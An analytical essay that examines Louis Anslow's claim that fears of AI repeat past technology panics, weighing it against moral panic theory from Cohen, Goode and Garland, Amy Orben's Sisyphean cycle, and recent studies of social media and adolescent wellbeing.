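# Moral panic research and Louis Anslow's argument about AI fears

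## What Anslow argues about fears of AI

Louis Anslow is a writer and technologist who runs the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old newspaper reports about fears of new technologies. He argues that today's fears of artificial intelligence (AI) repeat those earlier fears, most of which proved exaggerated. People who agree with him often call the reaction to AI a moral panic, meaning a surge of public alarm, out of proportion to the harm done, that casts a person, group or thing as a threat to society's values. A technology panic is a period of intense worry about a certain technology among the general population.

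The clippings cover bicycles, elevators, radio and the Walkman, among other things. The stated purpose of Pessimists Archive is to teach people the history of "technophobia and moral panics", on the theory that looking back at old fears is the best cure for new ones. It also warns against "incumbent protectionism", meaning attacks on a newcomer by the businesses it threatens. One of Anslow's examples is the campaign that attacked factory-made ice as unnatural. The organisations that support the archive do so "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress", so it is an advocacy project as well as a historical one.

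Admirers of Pessimists Archive include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Andrew Ng. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen relied on it in his essay "AI Will Save the World" (June 2023). Pessimists Archive reprints a passage in which he wrote that its history of technology panics "makes the pattern vividly clear". Guzman (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* that Andreessen complained of "hysterical fear and paranoia" about AI and likened it to a moral panic.

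Anslow's three main pieces on AI all date from 2023. He doesn't state his premises in any of them, but his argument can be divided into four claims: fears of new technology recur, they have mostly proved wrong, fears of AI are of the same kind, and acting on such fears does harm. Someone could accept the first two and reject the last two, so each claim needs its own evidence. Anslow gives much more evidence for some than for others.

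### Fears of new technology recur

Anslow gives his longest series of examples in *Robots Have Been About to Take All the Jobs for 100 Years*, a decade-by-decade history that Pessimists Archive published in March 2023. In 1922 Raymond Fosdick of the Rockefeller Foundation asked graduating students at Wellesley College whether education could "run fast enough" for people to beat the machines. Around the same time The New York Times reviewed a book on social decay under the title "Will Machines Devour Man?", with a drawing of a person going into a sausage maker. In 1931 Einstein blamed machines for the distress of the Depression, and the economist John Maynard Keynes gave the worry its lasting name, "technological unemployment".

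Worries that automation would take people's jobs continued over the following decades. At the start of the 1940s, President Roosevelt warned Congress that the country had not found a way to deal with the surplus labour that automation was creating. President Kennedy's labour secretary feared that workers would end up on a "slag heap". In *The End of Work* (1995), Jeremy Rifkin predicted a "workless world", and Andrew Yang ran for president in 2020 on a promise of basic income, predicting that trucks would soon drive themselves. The worry spiked again when generative AI arrived in 2022 and 2023.

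The remedies recur along with the fears. At about the time of Roosevelt's warning, Senator Joseph O'Mahoney proposed a tax on employers who automated more than average. Bill Gates proposed a robot tax in the 2010s and again after the arrival of generative AI. The rebuttals recur too. Henry Ford wrote in the 1930s that every job a machine took led to 100 new ones. In 1955 President Eisenhower dismissed fears of automation as the kind that had "plagued people for 150 years and always proved groundless", which is more or less the argument Anslow made nearly seventy years later.

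Several of the peaks in this history fall in or near an economic slump: the short depression at the start of the 1920s, the Great Depression, and the downturn at the end of the 1950s that The Nation called the "Automation Depression". Anslow argues that in the 1930s people facing sudden mass unemployment with no obvious cause blamed machines, and that even great thinkers did so by reflex. This is a plausible account of how clever people came to be wrong, but it fits the latest episode badly. By Anslow's own account, the alarm over generative AI came when American employment figures were the best since the 1960s.

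The fear that machines will take over, rather than take jobs, also has a history. Anslow traces it in *The Original AI Doomer: Dr. Norbert Wiener*, which Pessimists Archive published in June 2023, three days before Andreessen's essay. He starts with the writer Samuel Butler, who predicted in the 1860s that machines would out-evolve and rule people. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, revived the prediction in a speech to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in late 1959. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and Anslow treats it as AI under an earlier name. Wiener said that people want slaves who are both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience don't go together. He also said that Butler's catastrophe would come nearer if machines kept improving.

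Wiener had been saying such things for a decade. In 1949 The New York Times asked him for an article on the "ultimate machine age". He compared machines to genies in bottles and wrote that they would do what people asked, not what people ought to have asked. He also foresaw factories without workers, mass unemployment, and automated weapons that could win a war on points while sacrificing everything the country cared about. The Times rejected two drafts, and the article did not run.

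These clippings show that someone prominent voiced the fear in almost every decade, but not how many people shared it. A clipping records what an editor thought worth printing, while a technology panic in the sense above requires worry across a population.

### They mostly proved wrong

Anslow's conclusion about jobs is milder than his title. He accepts that technology takes jobs, and writes that the debate is about how fast it takes them and how many it creates. He argues that people misjudge this because they can easily picture someone losing a job but can hardly picture jobs that nobody has invented yet. His evidence is overall employment in the United States, which was excellent a quarter of a century after Rifkin announced the end of work.

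That is a good answer to a forecast of general unemployment, but not to the narrower fears that some of the people in his history had. Anslow mentions the musicians whose work suffered when recorded sound arrived, and says that the visible damage lent support to the wider worry. A musician in 1930 who expected to lose his or her job may have been right. Peter Drucker, the management writer whom Anslow quotes in defence of automation, granted that it destroys jobs in some plants and industries while creating more overall.

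Anslow's case is harder to judge when the fear is machine takeover. He writes that Wiener's prophecies "didn't come true", like Butler's before them. But Wiener's warning about domination was conditional and had no date. He said the catastrophe would come nearer if machines operated at a higher and higher level. Sixty years without a catastrophe don't refute that warning, though machines that became that capable and stayed obedient would. By contrast, Anslow elsewhere cites *The Population Bomb*, by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, as predicting mass starvation by the 1970s, which anyone could check once the date had passed. One reader objected on roughly these grounds beneath the Wiener essay, arguing that Wiener's generation had underestimated how hard it would be to build such machines, and that the concern had not been tested before now.

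Anslow's other cases vary in the same way. According to the summary of his Pac-Man article on his author page at Freethink, an online magazine, a US surgeon general once warned that the game could make children violent, and officials' warnings about video games "were never proven true". An unproven warning is weaker evidence for Anslow than one that researchers have shown to be false.

Jason Feifer, who made a Pessimists Archive podcast with Anslow, worded the claim most carefully. "Maybe these fears will turn out to be justified," Feifer (2018) wrote of smartphones and social media, "but the track record for technological fear-mongering is not strong." In this version, history makes a new fear less likely to be right but doesn't prove it wrong. Feifer also described the podcast's subjects as "innovations now taken for granted", and a collection that starts from inventions people came to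 accept will contain many fears that look silly.

### Fears of AI are of the same kind

Anslow argues for the likeness in two ways, one from what people fear and the other from who is doing the fearing.

Anslow's essay on Wiener compares the content of past and present warnings. Wiener's line about machines doing what people ask, and not what they ought to ask, could have come from a present-day warning about AI. The responses are similar too. Arthur Samuel, an IBM expert, replied to Wiener that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will of its own. Today the AI researcher Yann LeCun pushes back and, Anslow says, gets called a corporate stooge for it. Most important for Anslow, Wiener knew about Butler's failed prediction and explained it away by saying that things were different now because machines had advanced so far and so fast. Anslow ends by joking that "this time - like last time -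 it is different".

The joke works because it shows that people have said "this time is different" before, but it doesn't show that the claim is false in 2023. Anslow gave a fairer rule in a 2021 post from the archive's Twitter account, which he embedded in his later article on AI campaigners. He said that to assess or regulate a new technology, people must ask how it is the same as well as how it is different. The Wiener essay covers only the similarities. A reader commenting on the history of job fears bluntly described a difference, arguing that earlier machines replaced muscle while AI replaces thought, so people are now in the position of the horse when the car came along.

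In a September 2023 opinion article for The Daily Beast, *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*, Anslow argues that people who raised alarms about social media are now doing the same about AI. The article focuses on Tristan Harris, who left Google, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about the harms of social media. In 2023 Harris and a colleague toured a presentation, "The AI Dilemma", which opened by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Harris also signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt to AI development. So did the investor Roger McNamee, the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, all of whom had previously warned about social media or free-flowing information.

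Anslow thinks that campaigners against addictive apps turned to AI to compete for attention. Their warnings sounded quaint once AI safety researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Connor Leahy were on the news talking about human extinction. Anslow calls these campaigners "science populists", a term he borrows from the neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan for gifted storytellers who spin sensational tales around scientific facts. He accuses Harris of relying on a weak survey of AI researchers and of getting history wrong by claiming that nobody ever said such things about the bicycle, when people did.

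This criticism is partly fair, but it applies only to Harris and others in his circle who moved from social media to AI. By Anslow's own account, Yudkowsky and Leahy were already warning about AI and drew the campaigners to the issue. Nor can Wiener plausibly have been looking for a cause to replace social media. The article also assumes that worry about social media was a panic, which researchers still dispute. If some of that worry was justified, the fact that the same people now worry about AI counts in their favor.

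### Acting on the fears does harm

Near the end of the Daily Beast article, Anslow argues that false alarms do harm, and he gives three examples from the past half-century. He says that opposition to nuclear power obstructed its development and so raised carbon emissions. He also says that panic about overpopulation led to forced sterilisation in China, and that Ehrlich's alarm influenced the one-child policy. His third example is the campaign against genetically modified crops, which he says caused millions of children in poor countries to go blind or die. He calls the fault common to all three "over-precaution".

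Anslow criticizes a version of the precautionary principle, the rule that a possible grave harm can justify restrictions before anyone has proved the harm. He argues that people who apply it consider the dangers of going ahead but forget the dangers of stopping. His example for AI is an interview in which Harris imagined AI producing a cure for cancer, which might have saved his own mother, and said he would refuse it if it meant releasing "some demon into the world". Anslow sees this as accepting a real loss to avoid a speculative one. Harris would presumably reply that the choice depends on how bad the speculative harm could be.

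Anslow's argument relies heavily on these cases, but he covers them all in one sentence, gives no figure beyond "millions," and doesn't try to separate the effect of public fear from other causes. With nuclear power and modified crops, the alleged harm comes from going without a useful technology. In China, it came from a government forcing a remedy on its people, and no invention was held back. The Chinese case therefore supports a warning about drastic measures taken out of fear, but provides little evidence about the harm of slowing a technology down.

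In his history of job fears, Anslow notes that Rifkin, after predicting the end of work, turned to genetically modified food and helped start the global movement against it. Rifkin was wrong about one technology and then, on Anslow's account, did serious damage by campaigning against another. Anslow suspects the same of Harris, with AI as the second technology.

### His position up to 2026

Anslow has since applied the argument to current events. A November 2023 headline on one of his Daily Beast articles blames "AI doomerism" for the turmoil at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, when its board dismissed its chief executive. Another, from March 2024, refers to "AI doomers" in Washington and concerns a government-funded report that recommended jail for unauthorised AI development. In July 2024 he wrote that deepfakes, realistic AI-made fakes of real people, "Haven't Destroyed Democracy—Yet". He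 does not oppose all regulation, and has presented a 1912 American attempt to ban fake photographs as a lesson in how best to regulate AI-altered images. The newsletter Pessimists Archive was still drawing parallels in October 2026, when it used the teaser "Remind you of anything?" for a piece on the computer proof that divided mathematicians in 1976.

Anslow does allow that one fear of AI deserves serious thought, in an interview with Stephen McBride of the Rational Optimist Society, a group that promotes optimism about technology. In *New Podcast: The only AI fear to take seriously*, McBride also credits him with a "Three P's" framework that "predicts every tech panic in history" and an idea called the "Frankenstein fallacy". McBride's written introduction doesn't explain the framework, the fallacy or the serious fear. Because Anslow grants that one fear of AI is reasonable, he needs a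 way to tell it from the others. A framework that fits every past panic can help him do that only if it doesn't also fit the warnings that were right.

The topics listed for a second interview, McBride's *New Podcast: Meet the 7 deadly cynics that kill tech*, include seven groups that hold back new technology and threaten the future of AI, and the reasons why "fear-mongers never pay for being wrong". Rob Tracinski writes in *Luddite Populism* that he and Anslow discussed a "Black Mirror fallacy", named after the dystopian television series, and a hostility to technology on both left and right that feeds illiberal politics.

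In his history of job fears, his Wiener essay and his article on Harris, Anslow does not mention Stanley Cohen, the sociologist who developed the concept of moral panic in 1972, or Amy Orben, the psychologist who in 2020 set out why technology panics recur. In these pieces he uses the word "panic" without drawing on their theories, applies it to fears he already takes to be mistaken, and offers no measure of how much alarm a danger of a given size would deserve.

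## How sociologists decide that a reaction is a moral panic

Unlike Anslow, sociologists who study moral panics need some idea of how much alarm a danger warrants. They use "disproportion" to mean the gap between the alarm and the best evidence of the danger, and they have argued since the 1980s about whether anyone can measure it.

### The mods and rockers

In 1964, members of two rival youth subcultures, the mods and the rockers, fought in English seaside towns. The fights were minor but drew a major response. In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, Cohen (1972) traced that response from start to finish and used it to develop a general account of how such episodes unfold.

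The reaction began in the newspapers. According to Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, the early coverage exaggerated what had happened, predicted worse if nobody acted, and turned the words "mod" and "rocker" into signs of menace. A reviewer in Children & Young People Now's *RESOURCES* column remembered Cohen's illustration of the last point, in which people at a bus stop were probably waiting for a bus unless they were mods, who were certain to be waiting for trouble. One editor described the incidents as "without parallel in English history", and there were rumours of troop reinforcements.

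By then the mods and rockers were folk devils, Cohen's name for a group that people treat as the threat during a moral panic. Moral entrepreneurs, meaning people or bodies that campaign to have something condemned or controlled, took up the issue, and accredited experts offered diagnoses and solutions. Police, courts and politicians now expected delinquency and saw signs of it everywhere. Legislators toughened a drugs law that was already planned and introduced another on criminal damage as a direct response. Cohen thought these measures were as much a ritual as a solution. Hardly anyone outside a few small groups had known the word "rocker" at the start of the 1960s, and by the end of the decade the public had almost stopped paying attention to mods and rockers.

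Cohen also theorised that the reaction made the behaviour worse, because young people labelled as warring gangs would start to act like them. Critcher reports that this was hard to prove, and Cohen later called it the weakest link in the book. Cohen's interviews with members of the public also complicated his account, because people could accept the newspapers' images and doubt them at the same time.

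### Five criteria

The sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the idea into a checklist in 1994. Critcher sets out their five criteria:

- Concern: people worry more than before about the behaviour of some group. Researchers can track this through opinion polls, media coverage and lobbying.
- Hostility: people treat the group as an enemy of respectable society.
- Consensus: at least a sizeable part of society agrees that the threat is real and serious, and that the group is to blame.
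- Disproportion: the concern is greater than it would be if it matched the objective harm.
- Volatility: the alarm flares up suddenly and dies down just as fast, though the same issue may return.

Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thinks this list omits two things that mattered to Cohen: moral soul-searching, and the belief that the conduct is a symptom of something larger, which people express by saying "It's not just this".

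A justified alarm could easily meet most of these conditions. People may feel concern about a real danger, agree about it, be hostile to whoever is causing it, and then quickly lose interest. Calling a reaction a moral panic is a criticism because it implies that the reaction is disproportionate, and Goode and Ben-Yehuda accepted that the whole concept depends on disproportion.

Their signs of disproportion include inflating or inventing statistics and ignoring other activities that are at least as harmful. Critcher gives the example of the American campaign over missing children in the 1980s, which the sociologist Joel Best studied. Campaigners claimed that 1.5 million children disappeared each year. Congress passed laws in 1982 and 1984 that set up a national recording system and a national centre for missing children. In 1985, journalists began to attack the excessive claims.

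*Moral panics and disproportionality* (Goode, 2008) gives a longer list of clues. Atrocity stories turn out to be false, people cite rare outcomes as though they were typical, and nobody checks whether the alleged harms are happening. Speakers use words such as "epidemic" and "plague", politicians propose suspending constitutional guarantees, and activists attach their own causes to the issue. False stories and unrepresentative cases are more useful clues than strong language or proposals for emergency powers, because they show a mismatch between the alarm and the facts. The other two show only that people are very alarmed, which they would also be in a real epidemic.

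### Whether anyone can measure disproportion

In 1978 Stuart Hall and four colleagues applied the idea to "mugging" in *Policing the Crisis*, a study of the British alarm over street robbery in 1972 and 1973. They described the official reaction as "out of all proportion" to the threat and claimed, controversially, that street robberies had not increased. In 1986 the criminologist P. A. J. Waddington objected that sociologists were calling reactions disproportionate without a way to measure disproportion. According to Garland, Waddington disputed both Hall and his colleagues' reading of the robbery figures and their judgment about what moral response violent crime deserves.

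More data would only partly answer this objection. Researchers can count robberies, but they have no scale for determining how much public anger a given number of robberies warrants.

In *Moral panics as cultural politics*, the introduction to his book's third edition, Cohen (2002) addressed this and other criticisms. He conceded that nobody can measure exactly how much crimes harm people, and that statistics don't capture what an event symbolises. He also saw a tension between wanting a universal measure and accepting that people construct it. But he insisted that in many cases ordinary fact-finding is enough to show that a reaction is out of proportion. If research showed that only about 200 people a year made bogus asylum claims, he argued, then talk of a country "flooded" with them would be disproportionate.

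Cohen also said that calling something a moral panic does not imply that the thing doesn't exist. The label means that people have exaggerated it, compared either with what better evidence shows about it or with more serious problems. One of his cases is the murder of two-year-old James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys in 1993. The murder was real and horrible, but the press was wrong about what it meant, because very few children kill other children and the number was not rising. After the trial judge said that violent videos might be part of the explanation, newspapers focused on the horror film *Child's Play 3*, and Scotland's largest video chain burned its copies. A senior police officer later revealed that checks on the boys' homes and on rental lists showed no sign that anyone in those homes had watched it. An observer can therefore say precisely what people exaggerated without denying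 that they had reason to be upset. Similarly, if fears of AI were a moral panic in Cohen's sense, that would not show that AI is safe.

Goode defends measurement with the example of LSD in the 1960s. In 1966 the head of a New Jersey drug commission called the drug a greater threat to the country than anything else, and more dangerous than the Vietnam War. In 1967 the journal *Science* published a report that LSD damaged chromosomes, and the news spread nationwide. A detailed refutation in 1971 got much less attention. Goode also compares LSD with alcohol, which is proven to harm unborn children but caused far less outrage at the time.

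The comparison with alcohol measures only relative concern. The result would be the same if Americans had worried the right amount about LSD and far too little about alcohol. Goode thinks any responsible reporter could have learned by telephoning an expert in 1967 that the chromosome study was shoddy. Perhaps so, but the full refutation took four years, and a parent who worried in the meantime was not obviously hysterical. Goode is more convincing when he points out that two other critics, Cornwell and Linders, contradicted themselves in 2002 by arguing that disproportion is impossible to measure and also that the alarm over LSD was proportionate.

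Garland separates facts from values. He thinks careful researchers can establish how often the conduct occurs, how much damage it does and even how large some risks are. But he thinks sociologists have no special authority on how wrong something is, and that disagreement about this is largely unavoidable.

Even the factual half is harder than it looks. Garland calls the British outcry over teenage shootings in February 2007 a "classic" moral panic and notes that police figures showed murder and gun crime falling. But he adds in a footnote that murders had fallen over the past year and risen over the past two decades, so whether the alarm seems excessive may depend on whether one compares 2007 with 2006 or with the 1980s.

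Garland also noticed that sociologists seldom apply the term to a worry they share. Philip Jenkins had written several books exposing moral panics when he set out to debunk fears of child pornography on the internet. He found far more of it than he expected and tried to raise the alarm himself. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, specialists declined to call the reaction a moral panic, although it fitted the model in most respects, partly because nobody yet knew how great the danger was. Garland thinks the main reason was respect for the dead and the frightened. Within about six years, other writers were using the term freely.

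This makes the label weak evidence by itself, though the concept can still be useful. Anyone who calls a reaction excessive must have some idea of what a fitting reaction would be, but Garland points out that the sociologists never developed a category for one.

### Denial, the opposite error

By 2002 Cohen was at least as worried about underreaction as overreaction. He distinguished three kinds of denial: that nothing happened, that something happened but it isn't what it looks like, and that it happened but wasn't really bad. He wrote that his politics involved *encouraging* something like moral panics about atrocities and mass suffering, and he wondered whether campaigners could deliberately recreate the conditions that had made the mods and rockers so alarming. Garland sympathises but dislikes the phrase "good moral panic" because "panic" implies a mistake. He prefers Émile Durkheim's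 idea of passionate, righteous outrage.

People can overreact and underreact to the same problem. In the 1980s and 1990s, stories spread in Britain and America of Satanic cults that abused and sacrificed children. Cohen calls this one of the purest cases of moral panic. Over the same years, staff and officials disbelieved or covered up complaints of real abuse in British children's homes. A researcher who knew about only one of these cases might conclude that society worries too much about child abuse, or too little. Pessimists Archive collects only examples of overreaction.

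### Why technological hazards fit the model badly

Cohen built his model for groups that break rules. In 2001 the sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued that it fits large technological hazards much less well. In the passage that Garland quotes, moral panics usually concern the moral failings of "dispossessed groups". Disputes over hazards such as nuclear accidents set many interest groups against one another over scientific claims that are hard to settle. Garland distinguishes disapproval of a moral threat from uncertainty about a material one.

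Cohen largely agreed. For example, he did not count the scare over "mad cow disease" as a moral panic. But he thought the distinction would disappear if people came to focus mainly on how irresponsible someone was to take a risk. This can happen even with a disease, as when many people treated AIDS as a moral judgment on gay men. Garland also warns against drawing Ungar's distinction too sharply.

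Only some fears of AI resemble moral panics. The hunt for writers who secretly use chatbots is close to Cohen's original case, with suspects, amateur detectives, unreliable detection tools and punishments, including lost book deals. The fear that advanced AI will escape human control is much further from it, because experts disagree about the science, the harm would be physical, and no weak or marginal group is to blame.

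Cohen said that a successful moral panic needs a "suitable enemy", a soft target with little power. He used this to explain why the police did not become folk devils after an official inquiry found institutional racism in their investigation of the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager. The police were strong enough to deny or play down the charge, and much of the press took their side. The largest AI companies are not soft targets either. Prominent people also argue publicly on both sides of the debate about AI, so there is no consensus like the one Cohen described among editors and bishops in 1964.

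The fear of losing control of AI may still be unreasonable. People can badly overestimate a material hazard without having a moral panic about it, and Amy Orben, who drew on Cohen, treated technologies themselves as the object of the panic. But showing that this fear is disproportionate would require estimating how likely and how bad the loss of control would be, and the sociology of deviance has no method for that. Counting past incidents settled the asylum example, but it can't settle a dispute about systems that nobody has built yet.

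### Two applications to AI

Two recent articles apply Cohen's idea to AI from opposite political positions. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) argues that the alarm over AI is an inverted moral panic. In Cohen's case, people in authority condemned a weak group they didn't belong to. Luccioni and LaCroix say that the main people warning of catastrophe from AI are executives, scientists and investors at the companies that make it, and that the folk devil is an imaginary, all-powerful version of their own product.

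Luccioni and LaCroix think the companies gain from this. A product that might destroy civilisation must be very powerful, and therefore valuable. Strict licensing rules might also hurt smaller competitors more than the leading firms. Meanwhile, the public pays less attention to what the industry is doing now, including straining electricity and water supplies, taking other people's work, and conducting surveillance.

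The reversal is less new than they suggest. Garland mentions record producers who tried to provoke a moral panic about ecstasy at raves to get free publicity. Goode and Ben-Yehuda also discussed an "elite-engineered" explanation, in which powerful people stir up alarm over a problem they know to be exaggerated to distract the public from other problems. That explanation would fit AI companies only if their executives disbelieved their own warnings. Luccioni and LaCroix give good reasons to think that the companies can profit from the alarm, but profit isn't evidence of disbelief.

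Luccioni and LaCroix mostly assume that the alarm about AI is disproportionate, which is what they need to show. Their only evidence that it exceeds the harm is a study by Novozhilova, Vu and Katz comparing users and non-users of AI companion apps. The study suggests that early fears of isolation were often exaggerated, but it has no bearing on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Luccioni and LaCroix call the catastrophic scenarios speculative but don't estimate how probable they are. Some of the warnings also come from people with nothing to sell. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves mention revered researchers and open letters with thousands of signatures, and Norbert Wiener was giving similar warnings in 1949, long before today's AI companies existed.

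Luccioni and LaCroix share Anslow's doubts about apocalyptic talk but draw different conclusions. They describe the social anxieties behind the panic as "genuine and justified" and complain that the panic directs those anxieties at the wrong target. Anslow warns against too much precaution, whereas they want regulators to enforce existing law against AI companies, legislators to write new laws for particular uses, and developers to disclose their environmental impact.

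Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, is much closer to Anslow. His *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it, and uses Cohen's theory to explain the fear. His examples include an 1899 newspaper article that warned of "brain-rot contagion" from magazines, and the 1950s campaign against comic books, which pushed publishers into censoring themselves. He also discusses elevators, which are in Anslow's archive too. A New York department store removed its passenger elevator because customers refused to use it. Legislators later passed some odd rules, such as Minnesota's requirement for licensed elevator operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

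These examples show that regulation can be clumsy, but they don't show that the fears were out of proportion to the danger. Dickinson admits that early elevators were dangerous and that "genuine risk" partly motivated the laws, and he gives no accident figures to compare with the alarm. The authorities' fear of the printing press was arguably accurate. Dickinson himself says that printing helped Martin Luther challenge the Church's authority, which is what the Church had come to fear. Most people today are glad of the result because they disagree with the Church's values, but that doesn't show that the Church misjudged the threat.

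Dickinson's legal argument doesn't depend on fears of AI being a moral panic. He accepts that ChatGPT did real harm when it falsely stated that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery, but he says the old law of defamation could already deal with it. He also argues that legislators can't predict how technology will develop and that large companies tend to capture the rules meant for them. Both claims could be true even if every fear of AI were justified. He would prefer judges to develop the law gradually, an approach that works mainly by compensating people after someone has harmed them. This would help a defamed mayor but would be of little use against a disaster too large to compensate, and the history of magazines and elevators is no basis for estimating how likely such a disaster is.

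## Why technology panics recur, according to Orben

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She judged more than half of them severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and wrote that many took these in "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". The children who consumed the most were more nervous and fearful, ate and slept worse, and had poorer general health.

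Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, discusses Preston's study alongside the spread of radio. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922, 17 million in 1932 and 44 million in 1940. By 1936, about nine in ten New York households had one, and children in those homes listened for one to three hours a day. Worry about radio has since almost disappeared, and Orben thinks many parents would now be delighted if their children gave up their phones for radio plays. But researchers compare social media to drugs, much as Preston compared radio to alcohol.

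Gruenberg, the director of the Child Study Association of America, had already described the pattern in 1935, writing that films, cars, telephones and cheap paperbacks had all alarmed parents before radio did. Orben asks why these panics recur and why research never settles the matter. She calls her answer the Sisyphean cycle, after Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to push a boulder uphill forever and watch it roll back down.

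### The four stages

The cycle starts with panic creation. A new technology takes up more and more of children's time, and adults connect it with whatever already worries them about the young, such as delinquency in the 1950s or depression in the 2010s. Orben puts much of the blame on technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change and that society can do little to steer it. People who believe this expect a device to affect every child in the same way, so the device becomes the obvious explanation for any change they dislike. The belief is hard to refute because they can always say the effects will show up later. It is also common among policymakers, 53% of whom agreed in one study that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop.

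Orben also uses Cohen's model of moral panic in her account of this stage. She thinks it helps explain how people become so worried, but not why politicians and scientists keep the cycle going.

Politicians get involved in the second stage, political outsourcing. They can win publicity by standing up for children against an industry, and a new medium is an easier target than poverty or bad schools. Orben's example is Senator Estes Kefauver, whose 1954 investigation of the original *Superman* series raised his profile before a run for president. But politicians don't know what the technology does, so they fund scientists to find out, and the scientists gain money and prestige by accepting.

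Politicians may then use the findings selectively. During the alarm over television, an American task force concluded that violent programmes were a major contributor to violence in society, although important earlier studies had found that television did not make children more aggressive. In 1989 an editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* warned professionals against playing down television's influence just because they lacked straightforward statistical proof.

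Orben calls the third stage wheel reinvention. Researchers have no shared theory of how media affect people, so they have little to carry over from one technology to the next. They begin by asking whether the whole technology harms children as a whole. Later they look at differences between children and between kinds of content, and later still at whether the influence runs both ways. When a new technology arrives, they return to the crude first question. Researchers were already asking in 1933 how the effects of films varied with age, sex and past experience, but the first researchers to study later media started again with "all children".

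In the last stage, there is no progress and a new panic begins. Good evidence arrives too late to guide policy. Orben relies here on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that nobody can foresee a technology's effects early on, when it would be easy to control. By the time the effects are clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. People usually stop worrying about one technology when they start worrying about another. Politicians then no longer have to act on the old one, and most people forget the research.

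### Her remedies

Orben rejects the precautionary principle as extreme, partly because the people who apply it tend to overlook a technology's benefits. Anslow makes the same complaint. But if Collingridge is right, governments that wait for proof can lose the chance to act, so Orben suggests a "science court", a panel of experts and interested parties that would recommend a policy before the evidence was complete. Other researchers would monitor the results and correct the policy as they learned more. She also favours technologies that are easy to alter after they have spread.

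For researchers, she proposes theories that apply across technologies, for instance by comparing what each one allows people to do. She also sets out five requirements for individual studies, which she calls the UnITED framework:

- Unique use: study a feature that sets the technology apart, and say how it could produce the effect. "Screen time" is too broad.
- Individual: say which people the claim covers, and whether it compares different people or follows changes within the same person.
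- Time frame: say whether the effect should appear after a minute or a year, and why.
- Effect size: report how large the effect is and why anyone should care about an effect of that size.
- Direction: consider whether the outcome might be influencing the use of the technology.

Preston met the first requirement fairly well, since she studied crime dramas rather than radio as a whole. She did worse on the last, because comparing heavy and light listeners can't rule out that nervous children sought out more crime dramas.

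### How others have read her

Orben's paper is a conceptual review. She combines historical examples and other people's theories into a plausible account of why concern keeps returning, but she doesn't count how many of the fears were wrong. Her examples are about children and the media they use in their spare time. She doesn't discuss mass unemployment or machines escaping human control, the fears Anslow has written most about.

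Orben's account makes it harder to call the old fears false. If researchers never worked out what radio did to children, they didn't show that it was harmless either. And if people stopped worrying about radio because television arrived, we can't tell from that whether the worry was justified. Orben also writes that truly harmful technologies may not have been invented yet, but "it is just a matter of time until they are", and she wants people to spot and curtail them quickly.

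The best-known popular version of Orben's theory leaves out most of this. Jason Feifer, Anslow's podcast partner, retold the theory in his 2022 book *Build for Tomorrow*, and Future, a website of Marc Andreessen's investment firm, published the passage. In Feifer's telling, scientists rush out weak studies and politicians act on them, whereas Orben's main complaint is that research comes too slowly for anyone to act well. He does report her wish that scientists would start collecting data years before the next panic. But he ends by advising readers to write down every time they love something they expected to hate, and to "say yes" next time. Like Pessimists Archive, such a list would leave out things people welcomed and later regretted.

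Grady and Castro (2023) describe a rival cycle, also with four stages, in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. In their account, few people know about a new tool at first. Campaigners, journalists and threatened industries then spread alarm. Next, the public tries the tool and sees that the alarm was exaggerated, and finally everyone moves on. They asked policymakers to pause new rules aimed at generative AI until "the hysteria dissipates".

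Orben argues that fears fade mainly because people's attention moves to something else. Grady and Castro also mention that new panics crowd out old ones, but in their cycle fears fade mainly because people learn. The difference matters for policy. A government loses little by waiting if fear declines as people discover the truth, but if their attention has only moved, the harm may still be there and will be harder to remove by then.

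One of Grady and Castro's examples doesn't fit their version well. In 1942 the American musicians' union banned its members from recording because it feared that records would put them out of work. Grady and Castro call the fear unfounded and say that it deflated once the union lifted the ban. But the union lifted the ban in return for royalties, so the musicians were compensated for a grievance rather than shown that they had nothing to worry about.

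### Social media as a test case

Social media is the technology Orben knows best, and researchers still disagree about it. In 2019 she and Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist at Oxford, analysed three large surveys of adolescents in many ways, so that the result would not depend on one convenient choice of method. The Oxford Internet Institute announced that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in the adolescents' wellbeing. *Scientific American* remarked that eating potatoes had nearly as strong an association with wellbeing, and Feifer repeated the comparison.

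This finding was a useful correction to loud claims about a ruined generation, but it concerned digital technology in general. A year later, Orben told researchers to avoid such broad categories. A weak average could hide a stronger effect of particular apps on particular children.

*Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis in *JAMA Pediatrics*, combined up to 153 studies that followed children over time. Children who used social media more tended to have more depression later, with a correlation of 0.09. Squaring this gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, about 0.8%. Social media use was also correlated with more substance use (0.14) and lower school achievement (−0.07). Video game use was correlated with more aggression, but also with slightly better attention.

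These numbers are still small, though they can sound larger in other units. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* uses data on 1,195 Melbourne pupils, followed over time, to estimate that adolescents who used social media for more than two hours a day had about six more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 a year later than those who used it for under one hour.

The bigger problem is telling whether social media use causes depression, because only about a fifth of the results that Teague and colleagues collected accounted for how the children were doing at the start. If unhappy children use social media more and stay unhappy, use would predict later depression even if it had no effect.

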